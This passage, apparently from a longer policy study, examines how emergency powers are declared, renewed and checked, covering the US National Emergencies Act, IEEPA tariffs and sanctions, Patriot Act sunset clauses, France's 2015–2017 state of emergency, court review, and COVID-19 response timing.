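In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, presidents often acted first in a crisis, and Congress decided afterwards whether to approve. The First World War changed this, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a study for Congress (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). Between 1916 and the end of 1917, Congress passed 22 statutes that gave President Wilson power over private property in advance. One of them, the Trading with the Enemy Act, let him control financial dealings with foreign countries. In 1933 Congress extended that power to emergencies in peacetime, without saying when an emergency had to end.

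Presidents declared emergencies and left them in place. A Senate committee set up in 1973 found four still in force, as Little recounts for History.com: Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, Truman's emergency of 1950 over the Korean War, and two that Nixon had declared over a postal strike and a trade and currency crisis. Americans under 40 had spent their whole lives in a state of emergency. The committee also found about 470 provisions of law that gave the president extra powers in an emergency. Truman's Korean War declaration had also supplied legal authority for parts of the war in Vietnam.

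The committee had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and a chairman from each party. Its work led to the National Emergencies Act, which ended the powers that depended on the four old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

### How a declaration works

Under the Act, an emergency goes through these steps:

1. The president declares it, publishes the declaration and sends it to Congress. The Act does not define an emergency.
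2. He names the statutes whose powers he intends to use.
3. The emergency expires after one year unless he publishes a notice that it continues. He can do this as often as he likes.
4. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to meet and consider a vote on ending it.
5. Congress can end the emergency at any time, and so can the president.

Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 statutory powers that a president can use after declaring a national emergency. Some let the president take over communications facilities, control domestic transport or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. According to Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, nearly 100 of the powers require only that the president declare an emergency.

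Congress has never carried out the six-monthly review regularly. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that both houses treat the provision as allowing a vote but not requiring one. If a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, the committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and supporters can then force it to the floor. Congress did not hold such a vote until 2019. In March 2025 the House majority got around the deadline by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days for a resolution against the first of that year's emergency tariffs.

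### INS v. Chadha and the two-thirds hurdle

The 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both houses by simple majority and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed this check in a deportation case, INS v. Chadha, decided by seven votes to two on 23 June 1983. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States, but the House overruled them under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held that the House could not do this, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

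A concurrent resolution to end an emergency passes both houses but does not go to the president, so it failed the same test. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president will usually veto a resolution to end his own emergency, so in practice Congress needs two thirds of each house to end one. The table is based on every member voting, and its last row shows a reform that members of Congress have proposed.

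| Rule | Votes to end an emergency the president wants | Votes he needs to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1983 | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate | 218 in the House or 50 in the Senate |
| Since 1985 | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 146 in the House or 34 in the Senate |
| Proposed ARTICLE ONE Act | None, because it expires after 30 days | 218 in the House and 50 in the Senate, plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote |

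The president could therefore veto an attempt to end his own emergency powers. The Weimar constitution was stricter on this point. The narrow majority that annulled Brüning's decree in July 1930 would be too small to end an American emergency over the president's veto today. Congress is safer than the Reichstag was, however, because the president cannot dissolve it. The Act also sets an expiry date for emergencies, which Article 48 did not, but it fails Rossiter's condition that the people who hold the power should not decide when it ends.

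### What became of 91 emergencies

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. According to its dates, 47 were still in force on that day. Their median age was about 11 years, and 12 were more than 20 years old.

The oldest emergency still in effect dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency each year. President Trump extended it into its 48th year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, saying that relations with Iran are still not normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages.

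The yearly deadline has ended a few emergencies that nobody renewed, including the one over the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, but it does not seem to make presidents reconsider much. According to the Brennan Center, a second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late. The government then renewed it as if it had never lapsed.

Congress has ended only one of the 91 emergencies. In April 2023, President Biden signed its resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which he had already planned to end a month later. Presidents ended most of the others themselves, sometimes by replacing one emergency with another.

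### The law behind most emergencies

Most declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which Congress passed to give the president narrower peacetime powers than the Trading with the Enemy Act had. The president may use it against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, but the president also decides whether a threat qualifies. He can then freeze foreigners' assets and block payments and trade.

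Presidents first used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) mainly against foreign governments, and later against individuals and groups, such as terrorists, drug traffickers and hackers. The Patriot Act expanded the law in 2001. Casey and colleagues count 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, 39 of them still in force, and report that they often last nearly a decade. Congress did not try to end one until 2023.

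### Export controls without a statute

Presidents also used IEEPA to replace a statute that Congress had let expire. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government require licences for exports, such as advanced computers, that could help a hostile country. Congress gave the Act an expiry date and repeatedly failed to renew it in time. Each time it lapsed, the president declared an emergency, in effect over the lack of export controls, and kept the same regulations in force under IEEPA.

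| Emergency declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 1983 | 20 December 1983 | 2 months |
| 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | 15 months |
| 30 September 1990 | 30 September 1993 | 3 years |
| 30 June 1994 (replaced by a new one that August) | 4 April 2001 | 6 years 9 months |
| 17 August 2001 | Not ended by June 2026 | Nearly 25 years |

Congress passed a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018. Such an emergency had been in force for about 28 of the previous 35 years. The new law did not end the most recent of these emergencies. IEEPA still supports some controls related to weapons of mass destruction, as Casey and Wilhelm (2022) note, and Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025. In 2026 the Commerce Department extended its use of export controls to AI models.

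The first of these declarations is easy to defend. Without it, companies could have sold sensitive technology abroad while Congress argued, and some of those sales could not have been undone. But the emergency also removed the pressure on Congress to agree about export controls, because the controls continued whether it agreed or not. The EU institutions that amended the AI Act, by contrast, faced a deadline. An emergency power can therefore prolong the legislative delay used to justify it.

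### The border wall

Until 2019 presidents rarely used the Act to get around a decision of Congress. Trump did so on 15 February that year. He had asked for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border and Congress had given him $1.375 billion, so he declared an emergency that let him use military construction money. He said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Unlawful border crossings were then near a 40-year low, according to Goitein.

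The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended the emergency within a month. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, which he also vetoed.

The border emergency lasted 23 months. Large majorities in Congress had been unable to end it, but Biden did so on 20 January 2021, his first day in office after defeating Trump in the election. The finished stretches of wall stayed up. Trump declared the emergency again on the day he returned to office in 2025.

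Biden used the same method in 2022, when he relied on the COVID-19 emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt after Congress had declined to do so. The Supreme Court blocked the plan the following year.

In his second term, Trump declared nine emergencies in eight months, by Goitein's count. Biden had declared 11 in four years. One of Trump's emergencies concerned an energy shortage, although the United States is the world's largest exporter of oil and natural gas. Diamond writes that agencies used it to keep coal plants open and scale back environmental reviews, while the administration tried to stop wind projects.

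### The tariff case

On 1 February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and used IEEPA to tax imports from Canada, Mexico and China. On 2 April he declared another over the trade deficit and announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on most imports. The rates reached 145 percent on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them. The government argued in court that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them, and pointed out that Nixon had put a surcharge on imports in 1971.

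The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on 28 May, eight weeks after the April declaration, and a federal appeals court agreed in August. But the tariffs stayed in force because the lower courts suspended their own rulings until the Supreme Court could decide (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Supreme Court heard the case, Learning Resources v. Trump, on 5 November and held by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the majority found nothing in the statute that transferred that power.

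The ruling came more than a year after the first declaration and ten and a half months after the April one. By then the government had collected over $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Even a full refund would go to importers and would not compensate customers who paid higher prices. Congress was no quicker. The Senate voted 51 to 47 in October 2025 to end the trade emergency, but the House did not take up the resolution that year, and the president would probably have vetoed it.

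The courts eventually stopped the president on one of his most important policies, and he obeyed. That is much better than what happened in Germany. But the justices decided only what the statute allows, and left open whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was an emergency. Trump renewed that emergency in March 2026. Judges often refuse to examine a declaration because they regard it as a political question. If Congress lets the president use a power whenever he declares an emergency, a court has little left to review. Diamond's example is a waiver in the Defense Production Act, which governs industrial production for national defence.

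Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law lets a president act as quickly as IEEPA does, but it limits tariffs to 15 percent, and they expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

### Routine sanctions

The long list of emergencies is less alarming than it looks because most of them impose sanctions. In April 2022, 37 of the 40 then in force cited IEEPA. Such emergencies typically freeze particular people's property and restrict their finances, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2021). The South Sudan emergency, for example, covers officials accused of atrocities, and ending it after a year would release their money while they were still dangerous. Congress has often told presidents to use IEEPA in this way, so some scholars cited by Casey and colleagues regard the law as a quick way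 to carry out what Congress wants. Goitein, a strong critic of emergency rule, agrees that presidents have treated it as a general sanctions law and that Congress has largely accepted this.

The emergencies that did not rely on IEEPA partly support this defence. Presidents declared seven of them before 2025. Four, concerning Hurricane Katrina, H1N1, the border wall and COVID-19, ended within about three years, and the Katrina emergency lasted less than two months. The three that remain concern ships near Cuba (1996), the attacks of 11 September (2001) and Russian ships in American ports (2022).

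This record gives a rough idea of the reversal probability. Of the 71 emergencies declared at least five years before June 2026, 22 ended within five years, though new emergencies immediately replaced at least four of those. Using 22 out of 71, or 0.31, as the reversal probability gives a threshold of about 33 in the earlier calculation (45 − 39 × 0.31), so delay would have to be quite harmful to justify acting immediately. This estimate is too pessimistic if many of the sanctions were still needed, because the reversal probability concerns only measures that are no longer needed. Nobody has sorted the 91 emergencies by whether they were still needed, and people would disagree about many of them.

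The sanctions defence is persuasive for most individual programmes but weaker for the law they rely on. If sanctions are routine, Congress could authorize them in an ordinary statute, with a procedure for people listed by mistake. Decades of routine renewals also made emergency declarations seem unimportant, and the president used the same law to impose the 2025 tariffs. Congress had tolerated broad powers because presidents used them modestly, and it had no easy way to take them back when one president stopped doing so.

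### Bills to require approval

The best-known reform would require Congress's approval for an emergency to continue. A Senate committee voted 12 to 2 to advance the first ARTICLE ONE Act in July 2019, according to the Project On Government Oversight. Neither that bill nor a version that a House committee approved in 2024 became law. Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the bill in the House on 20 August 2026.

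The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would still let the president declare an emergency and act the same day. The emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved both the declaration and the powers he wanted to use, and each yearly renewal would need another vote. If Congress did not approve, he could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances during that term. Committees would have ten days to act, and a minority in the Senate could not block the vote. If an attack prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it next convened.

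The bill would still let a president act quickly, but an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Under this rule, the border-wall emergency would have ended in March 2019, because majorities in both houses opposed it. The bill would do little to restrain a president whose party controls Congress and votes with him. It could also end a justified emergency if Congress deadlocked, although 30 days is usually enough time to make the case for a real one.

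The bill exempts emergencies that use only IEEPA, so it would apply to about five of the 47 in force in June. *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026) quotes Cohen as saying that an emergency from the Carter administration "should not still be in effect". But that emergency, which concerns Iran, relies on IEEPA, so his bill would not affect it. The bill would probably also have left the 2025 tariffs to the courts. The exemption spares Congress dozens of votes on sanctions each year, but it also leaves the most heavily used emergency law as it is. A narrower exemption, limited to freezing the assets of named people, would avoid most of that problem.

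The National Emergencies Reform Act, introduced in June 2025, would require approval and end every emergency after five years, according to Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025). If that limit covered sanctions, 34 of the 47 emergencies would already have passed it. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) includes a review of emergencies with an IEEPA exemption like Cohen and Roy's. It would also limit the president's wartime powers over communications and require him to show Congress the secret emergency orders that the White House drafts in advance.

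All these bills are meant to stop presidents from using the veto to keep an emergency in force, but the president can veto the bills too. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 will be far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. A reform that took effect only after the next presidential election might have a better chance, because neither party could be sure which party's president it would restrain.

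## Counter-terrorism powers in the United States and France

Several of the bills to reform emergency powers rely on expiry dates. Congress already set such dates for some of the surveillance powers it adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and France did the same for the state of emergency it declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Legislators in both countries had to vote repeatedly on renewal, and they ended a few of the powers, narrowed others and kept most.

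### The Patriot Act and its expiry dates

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The act made it easier for the government to tap phones, search homes and obtain records. The House Judiciary Committee had negotiated a more cautious bill and approved it 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a version closer to what the administration wanted. The House passed the final text 357 to 66, and the Senate passed it 98 to 1.

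Members who distrusted the new powers did win a sunset clause for 16 of the surveillance provisions, which were due to end on 31 December 2005. The rest of the Act was permanent from the start. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, traces the three powers that stayed temporary the longest:

- Section 206 of the Act allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who keeps changing phones.
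- Section 215 let the FBI demand "any tangible thing", such as business records, with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret.
- The "lone wolf" provision, which Congress added in 2004, allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to any group.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended the powers for a few weeks, then in March 2006 made 14 of the original 16 permanent and set a new date for the rest |
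| 31 December 2009 | Extended the remaining three for two months, then for a year |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended them for three months |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended them for four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then renewed them with new limits on section 215 |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended them for three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse |

The first deadline led Congress to improve the law. Senators blocked the renewal in December 2005, and the version that passed the following March let companies challenge a section 215 order before a judge. It also required a high-ranking FBI official to approve any request for library, medical or gun-sale records. At later deadlines, Congress mostly passed short extensions. The Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used the lone wolf provision, but Congress renewed it six more times.

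### The secret use of section 215

Soon after the 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The agency did this without using section 215 until 2006, when the government persuaded the surveillance court that the section allowed it.

Congress had just changed section 215 to require the FBI to show "reasonable grounds" to believe that the items it wanted were relevant to an investigation. The government argued that everyone's phone records were relevant because analysts could find a terrorist's contacts only by searching the whole collection. The court accepted this argument, so a test that Congress had added as a restriction became the legal basis for collecting nearly everyone's phone records.

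Most members of Congress did not know about the programme when Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The administration had prepared a classified description for them, but in 2011 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the programme but could only warn that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law. The public found out in June 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

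The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, reported on the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records "made a concrete difference" to a terrorism investigation. According to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, three of the board's five members concluded that section 215 did not authorize the programme, and two disagreed. In May 2015, a federal appeals court also concluded that section 215 did not authorize it.

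The powers were due to expire a few weeks after that ruling, which helped the reformers because supporters of surveillance needed a new law. ZwillGen's *Three Provisions of PATRIOT Act Expired* (2015), a law firm's note, called the one-day lapse the first rollback of surveillance since the attacks. The USA FREEDOM Act, passed on 2 June 2015, ended bulk collection and required the government to name a specific person, account or device. If it named Alice's phone number, it could get the record of her call to Bob and the records of Bob's other calls, but not everyone's call records.

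In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of call records from this smaller programme because phone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive, and it later shut the programme down. In March 2020 the House passed a renewal of section 215, and two months later the Senate passed a different version. EFF, a digital-rights group, explains that the two chambers never agreed on one text, so all three powers expired. They still apply to investigations that began before the expiry date, so the FBI can keep using them against an organization it was already investigating.

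The 2010 and 2011 deadlines did not expose the phone programme. An expiry date forces a vote, but legislators cannot judge a power if they do not know how the government is using it. After they learned this from the leak, they could use the next deadline to act.

### A war authorization with no end date

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, three days after the 11 September attacks, by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. The White House had first asked for authority to prevent any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Congress authorised force only against those who had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured the attackers. Even in three days, legislators removed the most open-ended part of the proposal, but they did not set an expiry date.

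Presidents of both parties later recovered much of what Congress had refused. They applied the authorization to "associated forces" of al-Qaida and then to the Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. Bomboy's *Looking Back* (2026) cites a count showing that presidents had relied on the authorization in at least 22 countries by 2021. American troops left Afghanistan that year, but the authorization is still in force, and the government has recently cited it for strikes in Nigeria. Vladeck's *Justice Breyer and the AUMF* describes a "rather stunning drift of war powers" to the executive, which Congress accepted by not changing the text.

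In December 2025 Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq. The same month, two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025), but it has not progressed. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that successive administrations have stretched the 2001 authorization to fight a worldwide war with no foreseeable end.

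Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, replies in effect that repeal would change less than its supporters hope. The United States now holds few detainees, and presidents have developed theories that the Constitution itself lets them use force. For example, the administration did not cite the 2001 authorization for its military action against Iran. Goldsmith also thinks Congress has approved and managed the fight against terrorists through other laws, a view that *Congress's Intimate Involvement in Managing the Forever War* (2023) explains in more detail. If he is right, counting repealed statutes overstates how much power presidents give back, because Congress may repeal a law only once presidents no longer need it.

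### The French emergency and its six extensions

The French parliament created the state of emergency in a 1955 law, during the Algerian war. The government can declare an emergency for twelve days, and only parliament can extend it. President François Hollande declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, when gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Officials could then order searches and confine people to their homes for part of the day without a judge's approval.

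Gauvain's 2017 report for the National Assembly, *Rapport sur le projet de loi renforçant la sécurité intérieure*, lists the extensions and the reasons for them.

| Extension law | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | 3 months | The Paris attacks |
| 19 February 2016 | 3 months | Continuing threat |
| 20 May 2016 | 2 months, without the power to search homes | The European football championship and the Tour de France |
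| 21 July 2016 | 6 months, with searches restored | The Nice attack of 14 July |
| 19 December 2016 | 7 months | The presidential and parliamentary elections |
| 11 July 2017 | Nearly 4 months | Time to pass a permanent law |

On 14 July 2016, Hollande announced that he would let the emergency expire on the 26th. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency within a week. *État d'urgence, terrorisme et sécurité intérieure* (Callon, Lévy and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of situation a trap. A government that has presented emergency powers as its answer to terrorism can hardly drop them while the threat lasts, and this threat showed no sign of ending.

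Parliament did little to slow extensions of the state of emergency. The National Assembly approved the first by 551 votes to 6, and the vote in May 2016 was 46 to 20 in a chamber of 577 members. The government had asked for power to confine people at home for eight hours a day, and parliament raised this to twelve. Hennette-Vauchez (2018), in *La France sous état d'urgence (14 novembre 2015-1er novembre 2017)*, notes that parliament often spent only 48 hours on an extension, with one reading in each chamber.

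She also describes how little anyone checked the government's claim that the threat persisted. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on draft laws, agreed with the claim based on evidence from the government. Many legislators then relied on the Conseil's opinion. Several institutions examined the claim, but they all relied on the government's evidence, so they lacked the independence that Hamilton's argument requires.

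### Searches, house arrests and climate activists

The police made 3,594 of their 4,457 searches in the first six months, according to Nice-Premium, a local news site. The French Senate's *Bilan de l'état d'urgence* (2016) reports that 3,023 searches up to late April 2016 led to 593 legal proceedings, including 222 for weapons offences, 206 for drugs and 9 for terrorism. Human Rights Watch reported only six terrorism investigations by July 2016, from nearly 4,000 raids and 400 house arrests that mostly targeted Muslims.

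Searches were least accurate in the first weeks, when speed seemed most valuable. A second Senate count, *Bilan de l'État d'urgence*, gives 25 terrorism cases from 590 searches ordered after 22 July 2016, or about 42 per thousand, compared with 3 per thousand at the beginning. The two counts may define terrorism cases differently, but the gap is large, and Gauvain also says that the authorities became more selective.

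Gauvain still considers the emergency useful, especially just after the attacks. The police had seized 75 military-grade weapons by April 2016, and some searches may have disrupted plots or produced intelligence without leading to a trial. But a parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2016 that the emergency had only a limited effect on security, and it found serious failures in how intelligence services analysed the information they already had.

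Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Before the United Nations climate conference in Paris, which opened on 30 November 2015, the interior ministry put 24 climate activists under house arrest because it feared violent demonstrations. Several went to court, but the Conseil d'État ruled on 11 December that under the 1955 law, the threat a person posed did not have to be linked to the danger that justified the emergency. The court reasoned that because the police were busy with terrorism, the government could confine anyone likely to cause serious disorder.

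That ruling allowed wider use of the powers. Hennette-Vauchez mentions orders connected with the clearing of a migrant camp in Calais and with Nuit Debout, a protest movement in Paris. Amnesty International counted 639 orders barring individuals from demonstrations up to May 2017, 574 of them over protests against a labour law reform. By mid-2017 the government had also issued 708 house-arrest orders against 439 people.

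### From emergency law to ordinary law

President Emmanuel Macron ended the emergency on 1 November 2017, after 719 days. Parliament had just passed an internal security law (SILT, from its French initials) that kept versions of four emergency powers. Officials could still set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict individuals' movements, and search homes.

The new versions were weaker. Officials could use them only to prevent terrorism, so they could not have confined the climate activists. A judge had to approve each search beforehand. People under a control order had to stay within an area at least as large as their town, instead of staying home for half the day, and the order could last no longer than a year. But some people who were under house arrest when the emergency ended received a control order within a day or two.

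Parliament set the four powers to expire on 31 December 2020 and required a yearly report. The first report, the French government's *Mise en œuvre de la loi n° 2017-1510 du 30 octobre 2017* (2018), counted 199 security zones, 73 control orders and five mosque closures. It also credited one home search with preventing an attack. In December 2020, with the pandemic filling its agenda, parliament extended the powers for seven months. A law of 30 July 2021 then made all four permanent. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, struck out a part of that law that would have let some control orders on released prisoners last for two years.

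One emergency measure became permanent without a vote in parliament. Days after the attacks, the head of the national police allowed officers to carry their weapons off duty, on several conditions and only during the emergency. The interior minister dropped the conditions in January 2016 and made the permission permanent that July.

### What the expiry dates achieved

Of the 17 American surveillance powers with a sunset clause (the original 16 and the lone wolf provision), Congress made 14 permanent and let the other three lapse more than 18 years after the attacks. France made all four powers in the 2017 law permanent, but several other emergency powers, including the power to put people under house arrest for reasons unrelated to terrorism, ended with the emergency.

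In the calculation from the first section, a reversal probability of 3 in 17, or about 0.18, gives a threshold of 38. But the calculation assumes that a measure either ends or continues unchanged, and legislators often chose something in between. Suppose they cannot end a mistaken measure but can narrow it, so that the loss from keeping it falls from 150 to 80. The threshold then drops to about 21. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much of the benefit of an expiry date can come from giving legislators a chance to amend a power, even if they almost never let it expire.

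Sunset clauses may also make a dangerous law easier to pass. A member of Congress who doubts a proposal can vote for it because it is temporary, and four years later may find that nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would counter this by requiring a larger majority for each successive renewal. It is unclear whether Congress would have passed a milder Patriot Act if it could not have set expiry dates.

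### Posner and Vermeule's case for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think courts and legislatures should mostly let the executive decide during an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that every government trades some liberty for security, and that a new threat changes how much it should trade. The executive has the intelligence reports and can act within hours. Judges know little beyond what the parties tell them and usually rule months or years later. These weaknesses matter more in an emergency, so judges are more likely to make things worse if they overrule the executive at such a time.

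Posner and Vermeule accept that officials make mistakes in a crisis. They deny that fear makes officials much worse at weighing liberty against security, or that judges are immune to the same fear. They also doubt that emergency powers only ever expand, because Americans recovered their liberties after both world wars. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than the law does.

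The phone records programme raises a problem for the claim about the executive's knowledge. Most members of Congress knew less than the executive because the executive kept the programme secret, and even with its greater knowledge the executive did not notice that the programme was doing little good. The oversight board discovered this by reading the classified files. For AI, it is less clear that the executive knows most, since developers know more about their own models than any government office does.

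The law professor Stephen Holmes disputes the assumption that rules hinder quick action. Doctors and nurses in an emergency room follow strict procedures because they are in a hurry, and checking a patient's blood type before a transfusion causes a short delay that is much less harmful than a mismatch. His argument applies to the early French searches, which a quick check by someone outside the police might have improved. It applies less well to a danger nobody has met before, since people write such procedures from experience.

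David Cole, another law professor, objects that the people who gain security are often not the people who lose liberty. Most French voters never had their homes raided, and the foreigners held at the American prison in Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, could not vote. Elections do little to protect the people who lose liberty, which weakens Posner and Vermeule's case for relying on politics as a restraint.

### When judges did limit the powers

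In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court considered the case of an American citizen whom the military had held for more than two years as an enemy fighter. It accepted that the 2001 authorization allowed his detention but ruled that he must be able to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. The government never held that hearing. Less than four months after the ruling, it released him to Saudi Arabia on condition that he give up his citizenship. His release makes it hard to believe that he was as dangerous as officials had maintained.

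Two years later, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Court found that the president had set up military trials that Congress had not authorized. The ruling returned the decision to Congress, which then authorized new trials. Congress also barred the Guantanamo prisoners from asking a federal judge to review their detention, but the Court struck down that ban in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008).

A federal judge then examined the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene and five other men. The government had accused them of plotting to bomb the American embassy in Sarajevo, but dropped that accusation before the hearing. The judge ordered the release of five of the six, who had been in Guantanamo for nearly seven years, because the remaining case against them depended on a single unnamed source. The judge had found, through an ordinary court hearing, an error that the executive had not corrected despite its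 intelligence resources.

The timing of these cases, however, supports Posner and Vermeule. *Hamdi* came almost three years after the attacks, and the appeals court ruled against the phone programme nine years after the programme came under section 215. Posner and Vermeule could fairly say that judges did much as they recommend, deferring during the emergency and reasserting themselves afterwards. But later review cannot restore the seven years a man has spent in prison by mistake.

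Judges can act earlier and still achieve little. The surveillance court had secret information and approved the phone programme in advance, but it heard only the government's side and published no opinion explaining why the programme was legal until after the leak. French courts accepted unsigned and undated intelligence memos as evidence. In January 2016 the Conseil d'État refused to end the emergency, reasoning that the president had wide discretion to judge the danger.

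French judges were more effective against individual measures. Callon and colleagues report that officials sometimes withdrew an order as soon as its target went to court. By January 2018 the Constitutional Council had decided nine challenges to the emergency rules and ruled at least partly against the government in six. It often postponed the effect of a ruling so that parliament could rewrite the power. In June 2017, for example, it struck down a power to ban people from an area for obstructing the authorities "in any way whatsoever". Within five weeks parliament had passed a narrower version, which could no longer be used to bar people from their own homes.

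In February 2016 the Council had also stopped the police from copying data from computers during searches, because no judge had to approve it. Parliament restored the power that July but required a judge to decide within 48 hours whether the police could use the data. By the second Senate count, judges had received 91 requests, granted 81 and refused 6, with 4 still pending.

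## Emergency government during the COVID-19 pandemic

The effects of emergency powers are easier to study in the COVID-19 pandemic than after a terrorist attack, when hardly anyone can tell whether the powers are preventing another one. The same virus reached nearly every country within a few weeks in early 2020, so researchers can compare what happened in each. Waiting was also unusually harmful. If infections double every three days, as they did in some countries that March, a week's delay multiplies them about fivefold.

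Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier might have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The delay came from hesitation by ministers and their scientific advisers, not from Parliament, since a 1984 public health law already allowed ministers to order a lockdown.

### How quickly democracies acted

In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted nationwide measures such as closing schools and workplaces between 15 January and 30 March 2020. They compared the dates of 138 adoptions with each country's score on a 100-point index of electoral democracy. For each extra point, a country was about 6 percent less likely to adopt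 a measure on any given day.

They call the effect slight, but it compounds to a gap of about 43 percent between two countries nine points apart, which is one standard deviation in this sample. The estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from almost zero to about two thirds. The sample includes Hungary and Turkey but no closed dictatorship, so it provides little evidence on whether dictators are faster.

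Larger samples give mixed results. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) covered 173 countries up to October 2021 and also found that democracies were slower to introduce lockdown measures and chose milder ones. But across 186 countries up to mid-2021, autocracies were generally no quicker than democracies after allowing for wealth, government effectiveness and infection numbers. Any speed advantage autocracies had was probably small.

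Governments paid more attention to their neighbours than to their own death rates. In Sebhatu and colleagues' data, each earlier adoption in the same region raised a country's rate of adoption by about a third, while its death rate did little to predict adoption. Nearly 80 percent of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks, so some probably acted too early or too late for their own situation. Their agreement was weaker evidence for the measures than it seemed, because the governments had not judged independently.

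### Counting the deaths

Democracies reported many more COVID-19 deaths than autocracies. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data*, compared the official figures for up to 175 countries with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. They found no clear gap in excess deaths between democracies and autocracies, which indicated that autocracies had left many deaths out of their official figures. Among countries with capable administrations, democracies had fewer excess deaths.

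Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage*, also conclude that autocracies probably did better only in the official counts. They note that Turkey stopped publishing its total number of deaths. Excess mortality is an imperfect measure too, because it includes deaths from missed treatment for other illnesses and fell when influenza nearly disappeared.

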